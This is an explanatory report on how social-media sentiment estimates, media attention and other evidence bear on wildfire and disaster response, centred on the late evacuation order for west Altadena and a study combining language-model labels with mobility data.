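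The auditors did not establish that late or missing alerts caused or contributed to any death. A fast fire can make an alert late and also leave people less time to escape, so deaths in places with late alerts don't show that the delay was to blame. But most of the 31 people who died were over 50 or had a potential disability, and the auditors recommended more targeted evacuation help for people with such needs. Many of those people would also be hard to find through posts on X.

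### Why the order for west Altadena came late

Commanders could not see where the fire was going. High winds grounded all aircraft at 6:45 p.m., half an hour after the fire started. The fire first pushed east, as a 1993 fire in the same mountains had done, and commanders thought the zones already under evacuation orders gave them a large buffer up to Lake Avenue. County policy did not yet call for evacuation warnings in all zones bordering those under orders. A National Guard programme was tracking the fire's heat by satellite, but Citygate Associates found that commanders did not have its maps that night.

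Between about 1 and 2 a.m., crews were dealing with about 30 separate building fires, with a new request coming in every two minutes. After the radio report at 2:18, it took another 67 minutes to choose the zones, pass them to the county's emergency centre and send the orders.

Citygate concluded that there was "no failure" by commanders to request the orders sooner. This finding deserves some caution because the fire department asked for the review, the county's lawyers hired the firm, and its 14 interviews were with county personnel. The times are more reliable because they come largely from dispatch and alert records. The orders went out before the main fire front crossed Lake Avenue, but a building west of the avenue had been on fire two and a half hours earlier.

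The reviewers also disagreed about a phone call just before midnight. In September 2025, McChrystal Group reported that fire staff in the field remembered suggesting evacuation orders for the foothills as far west as La Cañada, but commanders did not remember this. Citygate then found text messages, sent minutes after the call, that listed only two zones in Sierra Madre, to the east. In an amendment to its *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026), McChrystal Group accepted that the texts do not confirm the suggestion. The texts don't disprove it either, because they may not have repeated everything said in the call.

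The governor ordered a third investigation, whose report of more than 700 pages appeared in October 2026. According to MyNewsLA's *State Investigation Affirms Failures of LA City, County Response* (2026), the report affirmed key failures by city and county agencies to plan, communicate and respond. Becker (2026), in *No single failure explains the devastation of the LA fires, report finds*, stresses its broader conclusion that the fires overwhelmed a system never designed for wind-driven fires of this kind.

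In February 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also opened a civil-rights investigation into whether unlawful discrimination by race, disability or age delayed the notice to west Altadena, a historically Black area. Bloomberg Government's *LA County’s Eaton Fire Response to Be Investigated by Bonta* (2026) reports that the inquiry will consider disparate impact, meaning whether the response harmed one group more than others, even unintentionally. Citygate saw no sign that commanders based decisions on race, age or income, but that finding concerns their intent and doesn't establish whether the response had a disparate impact.

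### What posts could have added that night

If a resident west of Lake Avenue had posted a photograph of flames and a street name at 1 a.m., the post might have reached commanders more than an hour before the radio report, but only if someone had time to read it. Citygate recommends that a specialist with no command duties gather intelligence from the start of very dangerous fires. That person could plausibly monitor social media posts too.

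Deciding which reports to believe would have been hard. People called 911 about fire west of Lake Avenue as early as 10:50 p.m., but none of the locations they gave appears in the state's later record of damaged buildings. Some callers may have misjudged where the flames were, and others may have seen small fires that somebody put out.

Sentiment would probably have been less useful than these reports, and perhaps misleading. According to Los Angeles County's summary, the phrase "The fire is moving east" spread on social media and made some residents west of Lake Avenue complacent. The phrase was broadly accurate early in the evening. A model would probably label it neutral, and people who believed it had less reason to post in fear. A sentiment estimate at 11 p.m. could therefore have shown west Altadena as one of the calmer places near the fire.

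### From 131,268 posts to 29 communities

The most direct attempt to estimate sentiment in these communities is *Beyond What Is Visible*, the October 2026 study in which Ma and colleagues compared language models' labels. They mainly wanted to improve estimates for places with few posts, so they combined the text with mobility data and borrowed posts from similar cities.

The researchers began with 131,268 X posts from January 2025 that Brandwatch had found using five search terms, such as "wildfire" and "CAfire", none of which named a specific fire. They located each post by its location tag, clues in the text or the user's profile, in that order. They then removed duplicates and posts from any city and date without usable mobility data. This left 28,267 posts, about a fifth, from 29 California communities.

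The mobility data came from a commercial dataset of visits to shops and other places, recorded from phones. The researchers converted the visits into daily flows between census tracts, dropped any route with fewer than five trips, and combined the rest by city. The records were not linked to the people who posted, so all posts from Altadena on a given day had the same movement figures.

One part of the model turned a post's text into a list of numbers, and another did the same for the movement figures. A third part combined the two lists and classified the sentiment as negative, neutral or positive. The model learned first from a large set of labels produced by the language model Mistral, then from posts labelled by hand. Two trained annotators labelled 2,000 posts for each disaster.

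The last step adapted the model to each city. The researchers identified similar cities using census data on income, age, housing and the like, along with FEMA's rating of wildfire risk. They trained the system to treat cities with similar risk ratings as similar. The ratings describe long-term risk rather than what happened that month, so a city that burned could be matched with one that did not.

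Each local post had a weight of 1 in this last round of training. A post borrowed from city j had a smaller weight:

weight = exp(γ × similarity of j) ÷ sum of exp(γ × similarity) over all the chosen cities

γ controls how much more weight the closest matches get. The cities' weights add to 1, but each city's weight applies to every one of its posts, so a city with many posts can still have a large influence. Suppose Town B has 12 labelled posts and borrows 60 from Town A at a weight of 0.7 and 100 from another town at 0.3. The borrowed posts would count as 42 + 30 = 72, and Town B's own posts would make up only a seventh of the total weight.

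### More accurate overall, less accurate on distress

The new model had a higher overall F1 score than Mistral in both disasters the researchers studied. This score is the average of the scores for the three labels. The second disaster was Hurricane Helene in Florida, for which they used 40,880 posts from 20 September to 5 October 2024.

| F1 score | Mistral | New model |
|---|---|---|
| California, overall | 0.51 | 0.59 |
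| California, negative posts | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| California, neutral posts | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| California, positive posts | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Helene, overall | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Helene, negative posts | 0.78 | 0.79 |

In California, the new model improved only on neutral and positive posts. It was worse on negative posts, which include most expressions of fear and loss, so an emergency manager looking for distress would have had reason to prefer Mistral despite its lower overall score.

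Most of the gain in California came from the mobility data. A version that used only text and treated all cities together had an F1 score of 0.28. Borrowing from similar cities raised that to 0.40, adding mobility data instead raised it to 0.55, and doing both raised it to 0.59. But the first version was a very weak baseline. Its F1 score and 71 percent accuracy are exactly what a model would get by labelling every post neutral if 71 percent of posts were neutral.

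In Florida, the new model's lead over Mistral could easily be chance. The published accuracies there all fit a test of 500 posts, in which case the new model labelled 389 correctly and Mistral 375. Ma and colleagues suggest that text alone already captured the negative tone of hurricane posts well, which left less for the other data to add.

### Malibu above Altadena

The researchers then calculated each city's net sentiment from running totals of positive and negative posts since the start of the period. Pasadena's score depended on the choice of model, as did at least one other city's.

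| City | Mistral | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | −0.33 | −1.00 |
| Malibu | −0.58 | −0.70 |
| Altadena | −0.65 | −0.40 |
| Pasadena | −0.61 | +0.25 |

If the county had sent help first to the place with the most negative sentiment, Mistral's estimates would have ranked Altadena first and Los Angeles last. The new model's estimates would have ranked Los Angeles first, Malibu second and Altadena third. The Eaton fire killed 19 people, 18 of them residents of west Altadena, while the Palisades fire, which reached both Los Angeles and Malibu, killed 12 in total. Deaths are an incomplete measure of need, and Malibu also suffered badly, but moving Altadena from first to third is hard to defend.

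The score for Los Angeles is also suspicious because it means the model found no positive posts, yet some of the city's nearly four million residents probably posted thanks to firefighters. Pasadena's score was positive even though crews had to evacuate about 250 patients from a convalescent hospital there on the first evening.

The new model may have detected gratitude in Pasadena that Mistral missed, or it may have missed distress. Its scores in California are consistent with either explanation. Neutral posts, which it labelled best, do not count towards net sentiment, so the city figures depend on the positive and negative labels, for which its F1 scores were below 0.5.

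Ma and colleagues consider the gap between Pasadena's and Altadena's scores a strength because it fits documented differences in evacuation timing. But the largest difference in timing was within Altadena. Five zones east of Lake Avenue received orders at 7:26 p.m., when the first Pasadena zone did, while the west did not receive them until 3:25 a.m. Altadena's single score of −0.40 covers both sides of the avenue, so readers can't tell from it which side was more frightened.

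Even a separate score for west Altadena would have come too late in this study, because the posts run to 31 January and people had to label some of them before the model could learn from them. A fair test of the first night would train a model on earlier fires, give it only posts sent before 3:25 a.m., and check whether it identified the area west of Lake Avenue before the 2:18 radio report. Ma and colleagues did not attempt this, and they may not have had enough locatable posts to do so.

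### What borrowing does to a small city

Merced, in California's Central Valley, is about 250 miles from Altadena. None of its hand-labelled posts was positive, and half were negative. After Ma and colleagues added posts from similar cities, 34 percent of Merced's training examples were positive and 39 percent were negative. All the positive examples came from those cities, and Ma and colleagues say the new distribution depends substantially on borrowed information.

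The original samples were probably tiny. Tulare, another Central Valley city, went from 27.27 percent positive and 54.55 percent negative to 20.78 percent positive and 25.97 percent negative. The smallest counts that fit are 3 and 6 out of 11 posts before borrowing, and 16 and 20 out of 77 afterwards. If those are right, 66 of Tulare's 77 examples came from elsewhere. Riverside is much larger, but its original percentages could have come from as few as 12 posts.

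Borrowing posts from similar places may still help a model label new posts correctly when it has seen only 11 from a city, too few to learn much about how people there express relief or fear. La Cañada Flintridge, which borders Altadena, had no negative posts in its original sample, but that isn't good evidence that nobody there was afraid. Borrowed posts could keep a model from learning this from the sample, but they can't show how residents felt.

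The effect was smaller in most of the Florida cities. Tampa's positive share fell only slightly, from 13.78 to 13.15 percent, but Palm Coast's more than doubled, from 5.00 to 11.16 percent.

### Sentiment and movement

Ma and colleagues also compared sentiment with movement in four places in each state. In the four California places, posts tended to be more positive when people moved around more. In Tampa, Jacksonville and Ocala, posts tended to be more negative when people moved around more. Daytona Beach showed almost no relationship.

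The study did not test why the direction changed, but a likely explanation is how the two disasters unfolded. The Los Angeles fires came suddenly. People left their homes, roads and businesses closed, and visits to everyday places would have fallen while people were most afraid. Movement and mood could then recover together. Forecasters had warned of Helene days ahead, so Floridians could make worried trips for fuel and supplies before the storm, stay home during it, and post with relief once it had passed. If this explanation is right, a rule that treated low movement as a sign of distress might have worked in Altadena but not in Tampa.

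The new model used movement to decide whether a post was negative, so its labels were likely to follow movement to some extent. The relationship between sentiment and movement therefore does not prove that the sentiment estimates were right, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it is not independent validation. In Altadena, movement accounted for 61 percent of the variation in the new model's sentiment, compared with 55 percent for the text-only version. In Los Angeles, the figures were only 19 and 12 percent. The text-only figures avoid this circularity, but they come from the version that apparently labelled every test post neutral.

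Using movement as an input also means that the estimate no longer measures only the feeling in the text. The same words, such as "still at home", could receive different labels in two cities because people moved more in one of them. An emergency manager who saw low sentiment and low movement on a dashboard might think that two independent sources agreed, when the sentiment estimate was partly based on the movement data.

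### Checking instead of sending

Ma and colleagues write that their system is meant to "direct attention and verification rather than automate resource allocation", and that sentiment is not a direct measure of need. A surprising score would be a reason to check emergency calls, power outages and reports from local organisations. They also want dashboards to show how much of an estimate comes from local posts and how much is borrowed.

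This is a fair answer to the objection that the new model would have ranked Malibu ahead of Altadena, because a poor ranking does less harm if it only affects whom an analyst calls first. But checking also takes staff, and the county had very few to spare at 1 a.m. on 8 January.

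## Does public attention move resources?

Social media posts can affect where an agency sends help even if nobody there uses sentiment estimates, because commanders and elected officials follow the news and social media. A fire that thousands of people are watching may draw more crews than an equally dangerous one that few have noticed. If agencies already overreact to attention, a tool that counts posts or scores their sentiment could make them overreact more.

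*Sustainable wildfire management meets social media* (Gong, Dimitrov and Bartolacci, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on social media. It compares tweets about California wildfires between 2007 and 2021 with the number of personnel deployed and the cost of fighting each fire. According to the University of Waterloo's announcement of the study, *The wildfire paradox*, posts can speed up a response but may also lead agencies to send more firefighters and equipment than they should. The researchers call this the "visibility-efficiency paradox".

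### Tweets, people and distance

Gong's team measured each fire's visibility with a gravity model, named after the physical force that grows with mass and weakens with distance:

visibility score = tweets × population of the nearest metropolitan area ÷ distance to it

Take two invented fires that each draw 1,000 tweets. One is 10 miles from a metropolitan area of 4 million people, and the other is 50 miles from one of 200,000:

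1,000 × 4,000,000 ÷ 10 = 400 million

1,000 × 200,000 ÷ 50 = 4 million

The first fire scores 100 times higher, although people tweeted about both equally.

Fires with higher scores had more personnel (a coefficient of 0.549). The relationship with cost was more complicated. On its own, the score had no significant effect on the cost per acre, and higher scores went with higher costs only when deployments were large. In simplified form, the researchers' cost model was:

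cost per acre = a + b × score + c × personnel + d × (score × personnel)

The last term, an interaction, lets the effect of the score depend on how many personnel are at the fire. Raising the score by one unit changes the predicted cost by b + d × personnel. Because the estimate of d was positive (0.353), the same rise in the score adds more to the predicted cost of a large deployment than of a small one. Gong's team interpret this as a sign that attention pushes agencies into sending too much.

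### Other explanations for the pattern

The timing of the tweets is a serious problem for that interpretation. The researchers counted tweets over the whole incident, so many may have been posted after crews arrived. A large deployment of engines and aircraft can itself prompt tweets, and a fire that burns for three weeks will accumulate both tweets and firefighters. Gong's dissertation, *Data-Driven Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, describes the model as capturing visibility before deployment, but the model can't do that with a count that runs to the end of the fire.

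Fires near cities also threaten more homes than remote ones do, so commanders have good reason to send more people to them, regardless of activity on Twitter. Resources for the Future's *As Wildfires Change the American West, Social Inequity Persists in Public Response* describes research in which a fire was 16 percent more likely to stop spreading when it approached a typical inhabited area. If the average property in its path was worth $400,000 instead of $200,000, the chance of stopping it rose by another 6.2 percent.

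The visibility score includes population and distance, so it could rise with the number of personnel even if no commander had seen a tweet. The dissertation reports that the score was more informative than tweet volume alone, as one would expect if population and distance accounted for much of the association between the score and personnel numbers.

Similarly, Plantinga, Walsh and Wibbenmeyer (2022) warn in *Priorities and Effectiveness in Wildfire Management* that a simple comparison can make it look as if spending more makes fires bigger, because managers put more effort into more threatening fires.

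Adding the interaction also did little to improve the model's predictions, reducing the mean error by about 0.3 percent, from 1,023.6 to 1,020.6. An improvement this small doesn't rule out a real effect, but it would be a poor reason to hold back crews from a fire that is getting a lot of attention.

Cost per acre is a questionable measure of waste too. Suppose one agency spends $1 million stopping a fire at 50 acres on the edge of a suburb, and another spends $10 million on a fire that burns 10,000 acres of forest. The first spent $20,000 per acre and the second $1,000, so the first looks 20 times less efficient, although it may have saved the suburb. To show overreaction, researchers would need to know how many lives and homes the extra crews saved, and whether sending them left another fire with too few.

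The study cannot show that emotional posts distort decisions either, because it measured how much people tweeted rather than what they felt. A thousand calm tweets about a road closure would count the same as a thousand angry ones about the governor. Gong's warning in the university's announcement about "highly emotional posts with limited informational content" is plausible, but it would need evidence from a different study.

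An earlier paper, *Digital strategies in wildfire management* (Gong, Dimitrov and Bartolacci, 2024), proposed adding social media measures to existing wildfire systems to help agencies predict, monitor and respond to fires. Gong and Dimitrov's concern about what happens once agencies do this is reasonable. A stronger test would count only tweets sent before the first big deployment, and compare fires that threatened similar numbers of homes in similar weather.

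### When the Olympics reduce disaster aid

In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a student shot six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, and US television networks covered the shooting but not the storm. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, the networks had covered a storm of similar size in India. Two days later, the US ambassador declared that storm a disaster, which entitled its victims to American relief. The victims of the 1999 storm received no US government relief.

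Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, tested whether this happened regularly. They studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries from 1968 to 2002. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance provided relief for 19 percent of them.

Worse disasters attract both coverage and aid, and officials who already want to help may alert reporters, so comparing disasters that made the news with those that did not would have been misleading. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore looked at what else was in the news, checking whether each disaster coincided with the Olympic Games and measuring how many minutes the evening news gave to its top three items over the following 40 days. Neither measure should affect how much harm a flood does in another country, and neither was significantly related to the number of people killed or affected.

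Both measures affected coverage and relief. When the top three news items took up 2.4 more minutes, a disaster's chance of appearing in the news fell by 4 percentage points and its chance of receiving relief fell by 3. During the Olympics, those chances fell by 5 and 6 points, respectively. A disaster during the Games needed three times as many casualties as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

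Dividing one fall by the other gives a rough estimate of what coverage itself does:

effect of coverage = fall in relief ÷ fall in coverage = 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75

The full calculation, which uses both measures, gives an effect of about 70 percentage points, with a standard error of 25. This estimate applies only to borderline disasters, which make the news when little else is happening but not otherwise. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake was certain to receive relief whatever the networks did, and many small disasters were certain not to. Eisensee and Strömberg think the average effect across all disasters is unlikely to exceed 16 points.

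Coverage also favours sudden, dramatic events. For every person killed by a volcano, almost 39,000 would have to die in a food shortage for the two disasters to have the same chance of making the news.

This is much stronger evidence than the California study that attention can move aid. But an ambassador deciding whether to declare a disaster is in a different position from a fire commander who can see flames and has a map of the nearest houses. Eisensee and Strömberg suggest that the media may influence foreign policy more than domestic policy, because people have less direct information about events abroad.

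Their result shows that disasters with less coverage were less likely to receive relief. It does not show overreaction, which would mean that disasters with more coverage received more than they needed. In the case of the two Indian storms, the obvious complaint is that the victims in 1999 received no relief.

### Newspapers, television and wildfires

Researchers have used similar methods on American wildfires, with conflicting results. *The effect of newspaper coverage and political pressure on wildfire suppression costs* (Donovan, Prestemon and Gebert, 2011) found that newspaper coverage and political pressure significantly affected the cost of fighting fires. To isolate the effect of coverage, the researchers used the distance between the fire and the newspaper's city. This works only if distance doesn't affect cost in any other way, but a fire close to a city is likely to threaten more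 people, which could itself raise the cost. The California visibility score has the same weakness.

*The Effects of Sociopolitical Pressure on Wildfire Suppression Efforts in the U.S.*, a working paper by Ageikina, covers fires from 1999 to 2014. It estimates the effect of newspaper coverage using major news events that happened just before each fire was discovered. More coverage led to significantly more personnel, but had no significant effect on the use of aircraft.

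Bryan (2024), in *Evaluating the Efficiency, Equity, and Effectiveness of Wildfire Suppression Strategy*, examined 4,336 days of firefighting on 265 fires that started between 2017 and 2019. In a simple comparison, each additional national television network that covered wildfires in a state was associated with about 0.75 more drops of retardant from large airtankers that day and about $210,000 more in spending. Bryan then estimated the effect of coverage using mass shootings and two other major events that had drawn the media away from wildfires, and found no significant effect on drops or spending.

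Bryan concludes that the simple comparison was misleading because aggressive firefighting attracts the media. This may well be right, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm it. The estimated effect of each additional network was a fall of about $1.5 million in daily spending, with a standard error of about the same size. The true effect could therefore be anything from a fall of roughly $4.4 million to a rise of $1.5 million, a range that easily includes the $210,000 from the simple comparison. Bryan also measured wildfire coverage for whole states, so a small fire in northern California would get the same figure as a famous one near Los Angeles.

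Ageikina's and Bryan's results are compatible because neither found a clear effect on aircraft, and Bryan did not count personnel separately. Attention may bring more firefighters but not more aircraft, perhaps because large airtankers are scarcer. There is still no reliable estimate of how many extra firefighters a given amount of attention brings, and none of these studies measured posts by the public.

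### Who gets protection after a fire

Attention can also affect what agencies do between fires. They reduce the risk of severe fires through fuel treatment, which means thinning forests or burning vegetation under controlled conditions. *Inequality in Agency Response* (Anderson, Plantinga and Wibbenmeyer, 2023) tested whether federal agencies were more likely to treat land near communities that had recently had a wildfire close by, and whether the response depended on who lived there.

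A nearby fire makes residents more aware of the danger and more likely to demand protection. Neither residents nor agencies choose when most fires start, so the researchers could compare communities that had just had a nearby fire with those that had not. They used ten years of records from the Forest Service, the Bureau of Land Management and the National Park Service.

Plantinga, writing for emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reports that a nearby fire raised the chance of a fuel treatment by 1.6 percentage points. The increase was 4.4 points larger, or about 6 points in total, in communities where the share of residents above the poverty line was one standard deviation higher. It was 3.1 points larger where the share with a college degree was one standard deviation higher. *Unequal Treatments*, a follow-up paper by Anderson, Plantinga and Wibbenmeyer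 (2022), puts these two differences at 40 and 30 percent of the usual rate of treatment. Whiter communities also received a larger response.

Agencies added projects after a fire even where the fire had already reduced the risk. They might have had a good reason to treat more land if the fire had revealed a danger they had overlooked. The 2035 Initiative's *Agencies prioritize wildfire risk reduction where risks are salient* makes the same criticism, that public demand often draws projects to lower-risk areas that have recently burned. Plantinga says the study's design also rules out the explanation that agencies were simply protecting expensive property.

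The researchers' explanation is that some communities find it easier to lobby. Federal law requires agencies to invite public comment on forest plans, and people with more money and education tend to take part in politics more. After the Roaring Lion fire in Montana, for instance, landowners in the Bitterroot Valley petitioned the Forest Service for fuel treatments. The study is good evidence that agencies respond more to some communities than to others, though it concerns public pressure in general rather than social-media posts.

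The pattern may be different while a fire is burning. In another part of the dissertation, Bryan found that areas where airtankers dropped no retardant had larger minority populations than areas where they did. The difference faded after Bryan accounted for vegetation, terrain and the likelihood of fire. Lobbying may matter more when an agency has months to choose a project than when it is responding to a fire. But if wealthier communities get more fuel treatment beforehand, treating everyone equally during the fire would not make up for that advantage.

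### Could help and attention feed each other?

If public attention brings help, and that help draws more attention, a small early advantage could grow. Suppose aircraft arrive at one fire, reporters film them, people share the footage, and officials feel pressure to send more. An equally dangerous fire in the next county gets no coverage and no aircraft. A campaign of fake posts could start the same process.

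Firefighting certainly makes good pictures. Montana Journalism Review's *How Journalists Fan the Flames of Wildfire in the West* quotes a researcher named Pyne, who says that journalists often present wildfires as a military fight, complete with uniforms and air support. But the evidence for the full loop is incomplete:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Help brings news coverage | Suggested by Bryan's results, but not shown directly |
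| News coverage brings posts | Plausible, but none of these studies tested it |
| Posts bring more help | Only a correlation, in the California study |
| News coverage brings more help | Shown for US relief abroad; mixed results for wildfires |

Even if every link is real, the loop may not matter much. Suppose an agency sends 100 extra firefighters to a fire, and the attention they attract brings another 20. If those 20 attract attention in the same proportion, they bring 4 more, and so on. When r is the number of additional firefighters that each firefighter brings, and r is below 1, the total is:

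total = first deployment ÷ (1 − r)

If r is 0.2, the 100 firefighters become 100 ÷ 0.8, or 125, but if r is 0.02, they become only 102. Nobody has measured r for a wildfire, and it would probably shrink as crews ran out or people lost interest. In Eisensee and Strömberg's data, 85 percent of the disasters covered on the evening news were covered on only one day.

### Attention as a remedy for neglect

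A community may also post many angry messages because help has not come. If an agency learned to discount places with many such posts, it could ignore the people it had already failed. Eisensee and Strömberg's estimate can also be read as supporting this concern, because news coverage often determined whether a borderline disaster received any American relief.

Publicity also helped draw the Forest Service's attention to the inequality in fuel treatments. After a New York Times article featured an early version of the research, the agency asked to learn more. Plantinga and the other researchers presented their work to several Forest Service groups in early 2021 and found the staff receptive and eager to address the problem. This response is encouraging, but Plantinga does not say whether the agency later changed where it put its projects.

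During a fire, public attention might help a commander obtain equipment that a regional office would otherwise refuse. Bryan tested this with records of denied requests for large airtankers. In one version of the analysis, each additional television network covering a state's fires led to about 0.6 fewer denials per fire each day. The effect was not significant in the version with the most controls, so the evidence is only suggestive.

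According to the University of Waterloo, Gong wants agencies to set clearer thresholds for escalating a response and stricter rules for committing resources, while still responding quickly and not ignoring social media. Gong also proposes "reverse audits" after an event, which would look for incidents with high physical risk but little public attention in order to correct neglect.

This proposal is useful even if the claim of overreaction is wrong, because an agency can ask whether a little-noticed fire got too few engines without first proving that a well-publicised one got too many. Such an audit could have found the 1999 storm in India, because its death toll was slightly higher than that of the earlier storm that received relief.

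An audit would work only if the agency had a measure of risk that did not depend on attention. Eisensee and Strömberg had no death toll for 1,498 of their 5,212 disasters, and they note that relief workers often collect these figures. A disaster that nobody responds to may therefore leave too little information for an auditor to notice it.

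## How an estimate should enter a decision

A reverse audit can improve only the response to the next disaster. During the current one, an emergency manager who receives a sentiment estimate has to decide how much it should count. It could trigger action automatically, be a weighted input to a formula, appear on a dashboard beside other information, or prompt someone to check on a place.

The choice matters a great deal for Towns A and B. The same fire has affected 10,000 people in each town, and need is equal. Because coverage differs, there are 60 posts from Town A and only 12 from Town B. The model is also less accurate in Town B, so it labels 40 percent of that town's posts negative, compared with 55 percent in Town A. That gives about 5 flagged posts in Town B and 33 in Town A. Suppose the county has 100 units of help to divide between them, such as seats on evacuation buses.

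### The same posts, four roles

If the county divided the seats by the number of flagged posts, Town A would get 33 ÷ (33 + 4.8), or 87 percent of them. Other rules give less lopsided results:

| Rule for dividing 100 seats | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| By number of flagged posts | 87 | 13 |
| By share of posts flagged | 58 | 42 |
| 90 percent by need, 10 percent by number of flagged posts | 54 | 46 |
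| By need alone | 50 | 50 |

A better model would hardly improve the first rule's results, because most of the gap comes from how many people post. A perfect model would flag 36 posts in Town A and about 7 in Town B, so Town B would still get only 17 seats. If the fire cut Town B's posts from 12 to 6, Town B would get only 7 seats under the original model.

Dividing the seats by the share of each town's posts that are flagged corrects for posting volume but not for the model's errors. Correcting those errors too would give each town 50 seats, but only because people in both towns happen to feel equally negative. Two towns with the same need could easily differ in mood, and they would then get different numbers of seats.

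An automatic trigger is the riskiest use of an estimate, because a crew leaves before anyone has read the posts. If the county sent a crew whenever half of a town's posts were negative, Town A would get one and Town B would not. Three more posts that the model labelled negative would be enough to send a crew to Town B, so the rule would also be easy to manipulate. A trigger set at ten flagged posts would be worse for Town B, because the model would flag only about 7 of its 12 posts even if all of them were truly negative.

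Giving posts a small weight in a formula limits the damage. With a 10 percent weight, Town B would get 45 seats even if nobody there posted. But the other 90 percent depends on a measure of need, and a county with a good measure may gain nothing by adding posts. In this example, the posts only move the split away from the right answer. Esparza and colleagues cite research after Hurricane Sandy in which a community's social and economic conditions predicted its disaster tweets better than its population or damage did.

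A dashboard does not determine how buses are divided, because one manager might ignore the estimate and another might send every bus to Town A. Building a dashboard that combines several kinds of evidence is also hard for a small office. Jensen and colleagues found that products for situational awareness tend to cover only some of the data an agency needs, and that 62 percent of the products they identified need technical work to connect to existing systems.

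A checking rule uses the lack of posts as information. The county might call any town with fewer than 2 posts per 1,000 affected people. Town B has 1.2, so someone would ask the fire station or a school principal there why so few people are posting. If they report that mobile service has failed and people need buses, the county can divide the seats equally. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) suggests a similar supporting role for AI in crises, comparing it to software that screens medical images for the cases a doctor should review first.

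### When acting is worth the cost

A simple rule can help an agency decide how much evidence it needs:

act if probability of danger × harm avoided > cost of acting

Suppose an evacuation order would prevent $20 million of harm if a fire reached a neighbourhood, counting deaths and injuries in money. Buses, police and shelters would cost $200,000. If the fire never came, the evacuation would cost another $500,000 in lost wages, hotel bills, road accidents and harm to frail people during the move. That figure should also include the risk that some residents ignore the next order.

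If the fire has a 5 percent chance of arriving, the expected benefit is $1 million. The expected cost is $200,000 + 0.95 × $500,000, or $675,000, so the county should issue the order. If the chance is 2 percent, the expected benefit falls to $400,000 and the expected cost is $690,000, so the county should wait. The benefit and cost are equal at about 3.4 percent. These figures are invented, and a real county would find the cost of lost trust especially hard to estimate.

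A sentiment estimate can change this decision only by changing the probability. Suppose weather and fire reports put the chance at 3 percent, just below the threshold. If very negative estimates were twice as common in places about to burn as in other places, seeing one would raise the chance to about 6 percent and justify the order. If they were equally common in both, the chance would stay at 3 percent. Nobody appears to have measured this for wildfires, so there is no good basis for letting sentiment tip the decision. But a phone call to Town B takes only a few minutes, so much weaker evidence can justify it.

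Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted dispatchers when it suspected a cardiac arrest. If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests but sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens. Sending about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognised may be worthwhile when a patient can die within minutes, provided that other patients are not waiting for those ambulances.

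The county can apply the rule to each town separately when it decides on warnings. But a crew can only be in one town at a time, so sending it to A means giving up the protection it could have provided in B. Suppose a crew costs $50,000 to send and would avoid $10 million of harm in either town if the fire arrived. If the chance of the fire arriving is 20 percent in A and 30 percent in B, the crew's expected benefit is $2 million in A and $3 million in B. Both far exceed $50,000, but the county should send the crew to B because the expected benefit is larger there.

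Waiting for certainty can also do harm. *Forecasting and decisions in the birth-death-suppression Markov model for wildfires* (2024), a mathematical study of how fires grow and shrink, found that even a little immediate firefighting can be worth more than a heavy effort later. A county should therefore set a time limit on checks. If nobody in Town B answers within ten minutes, it could send one vehicle to look. The model covers one fire at a time, so it does not address how to divide crews among simultaneous fires.

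Warnings that are easy to send also need some restraint, especially if software sends them without an official's approval. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports that people trusted government warnings more than AI warnings, and trusted both more when they agreed. When the two conflicted, people tended to follow the more serious one, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. A false automatic alarm could therefore lead people to evacuate even while the county was telling them to stay home.

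### What else an agency can check

Someone checking on Town B needs evidence that doesn't come from posts. Every source leaves something out:

| Evidence | What it can show | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | A specific problem, often with an address | People who can't get through or misjudge where the fire is |
| Power outages | Which areas have no electricity | Which households can't manage without it |
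| Mobility data | Whether people seem to have left | People whose phones are off or who don't have one |
| Satellite images | Damage or heat over a wide area | Delays, cloud, and people inside buildings |
| Vulnerability indexes | Where many residents are old, poor or disabled | What is happening now |
| Local organisations | Who needs help, sometimes by name | People they don't know |

Several of these sources can fail together. If Town B loses both its power and its mobile masts, then posts, emergency calls and recorded phone movements may all drop at once, and an analyst might mistake this for three separate signs that everyone has left. An outage map would help, but it counts accounts rather than people. Ma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 224,000 customers without power in Jacksonville during Hurricane Helene, which does not show how many of them relied on medical equipment.

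Vulnerability indexes combine census figures such as age, income and disability into a score for each area. They don't depend on who posts, which makes them useful for deciding where to check first. They can be out of date, though. When Esparza and colleagues studied flooding in New York in 2021, they used census data from 2018. A score for a whole area can also hide a single nursing home.

The size of the area also matters for public reports. Esparza and colleagues found fewer mismatches between flood reports and damage when they used larger areas. Part of the difference may come from their method, since they had damage claims only for the larger areas and estimated the number in each smaller one. Larger areas may give steadier figures, but they hide differences like the one between east and west Altadena.

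Satellite images don't depend on who posts, but AI can introduce a similar bias when it reads them. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (November 2026), Chen, Dai and colleagues tested 27 models on pairs of images from 43 disasters. Each pair showed the same area before the disaster, with every building intact, and afterwards, with visible damage. The researchers sometimes added a sentence that named the place but didn't mention a disaster.

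With no place name, the models reported damage in 7.4 percent of the images of intact buildings. The correct name raised this to 12.6 percent, and adding the date of the disaster raised it to 21.6 percent. When the researchers used the name of a place with no well-known disaster, false alarms fell to 2.5 percent, but the models detected damage in 54.5 percent of the damaged images, down from 68.5 percent with no name.

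The researchers then gave the models one search-and-rescue team and two sites, one damaged and one intact. The models sent the team to the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when that site had the name linked to a disaster than when it had the other name. This was a simulation, but the mistake resembles sending Town B's bus to Town A because A is better known. None of the common safeguards the researchers tried fully removed the effect, and each either made the models miss more damage or left more cases unanswered. An analyst should therefore look at the image before acting on the model's description.

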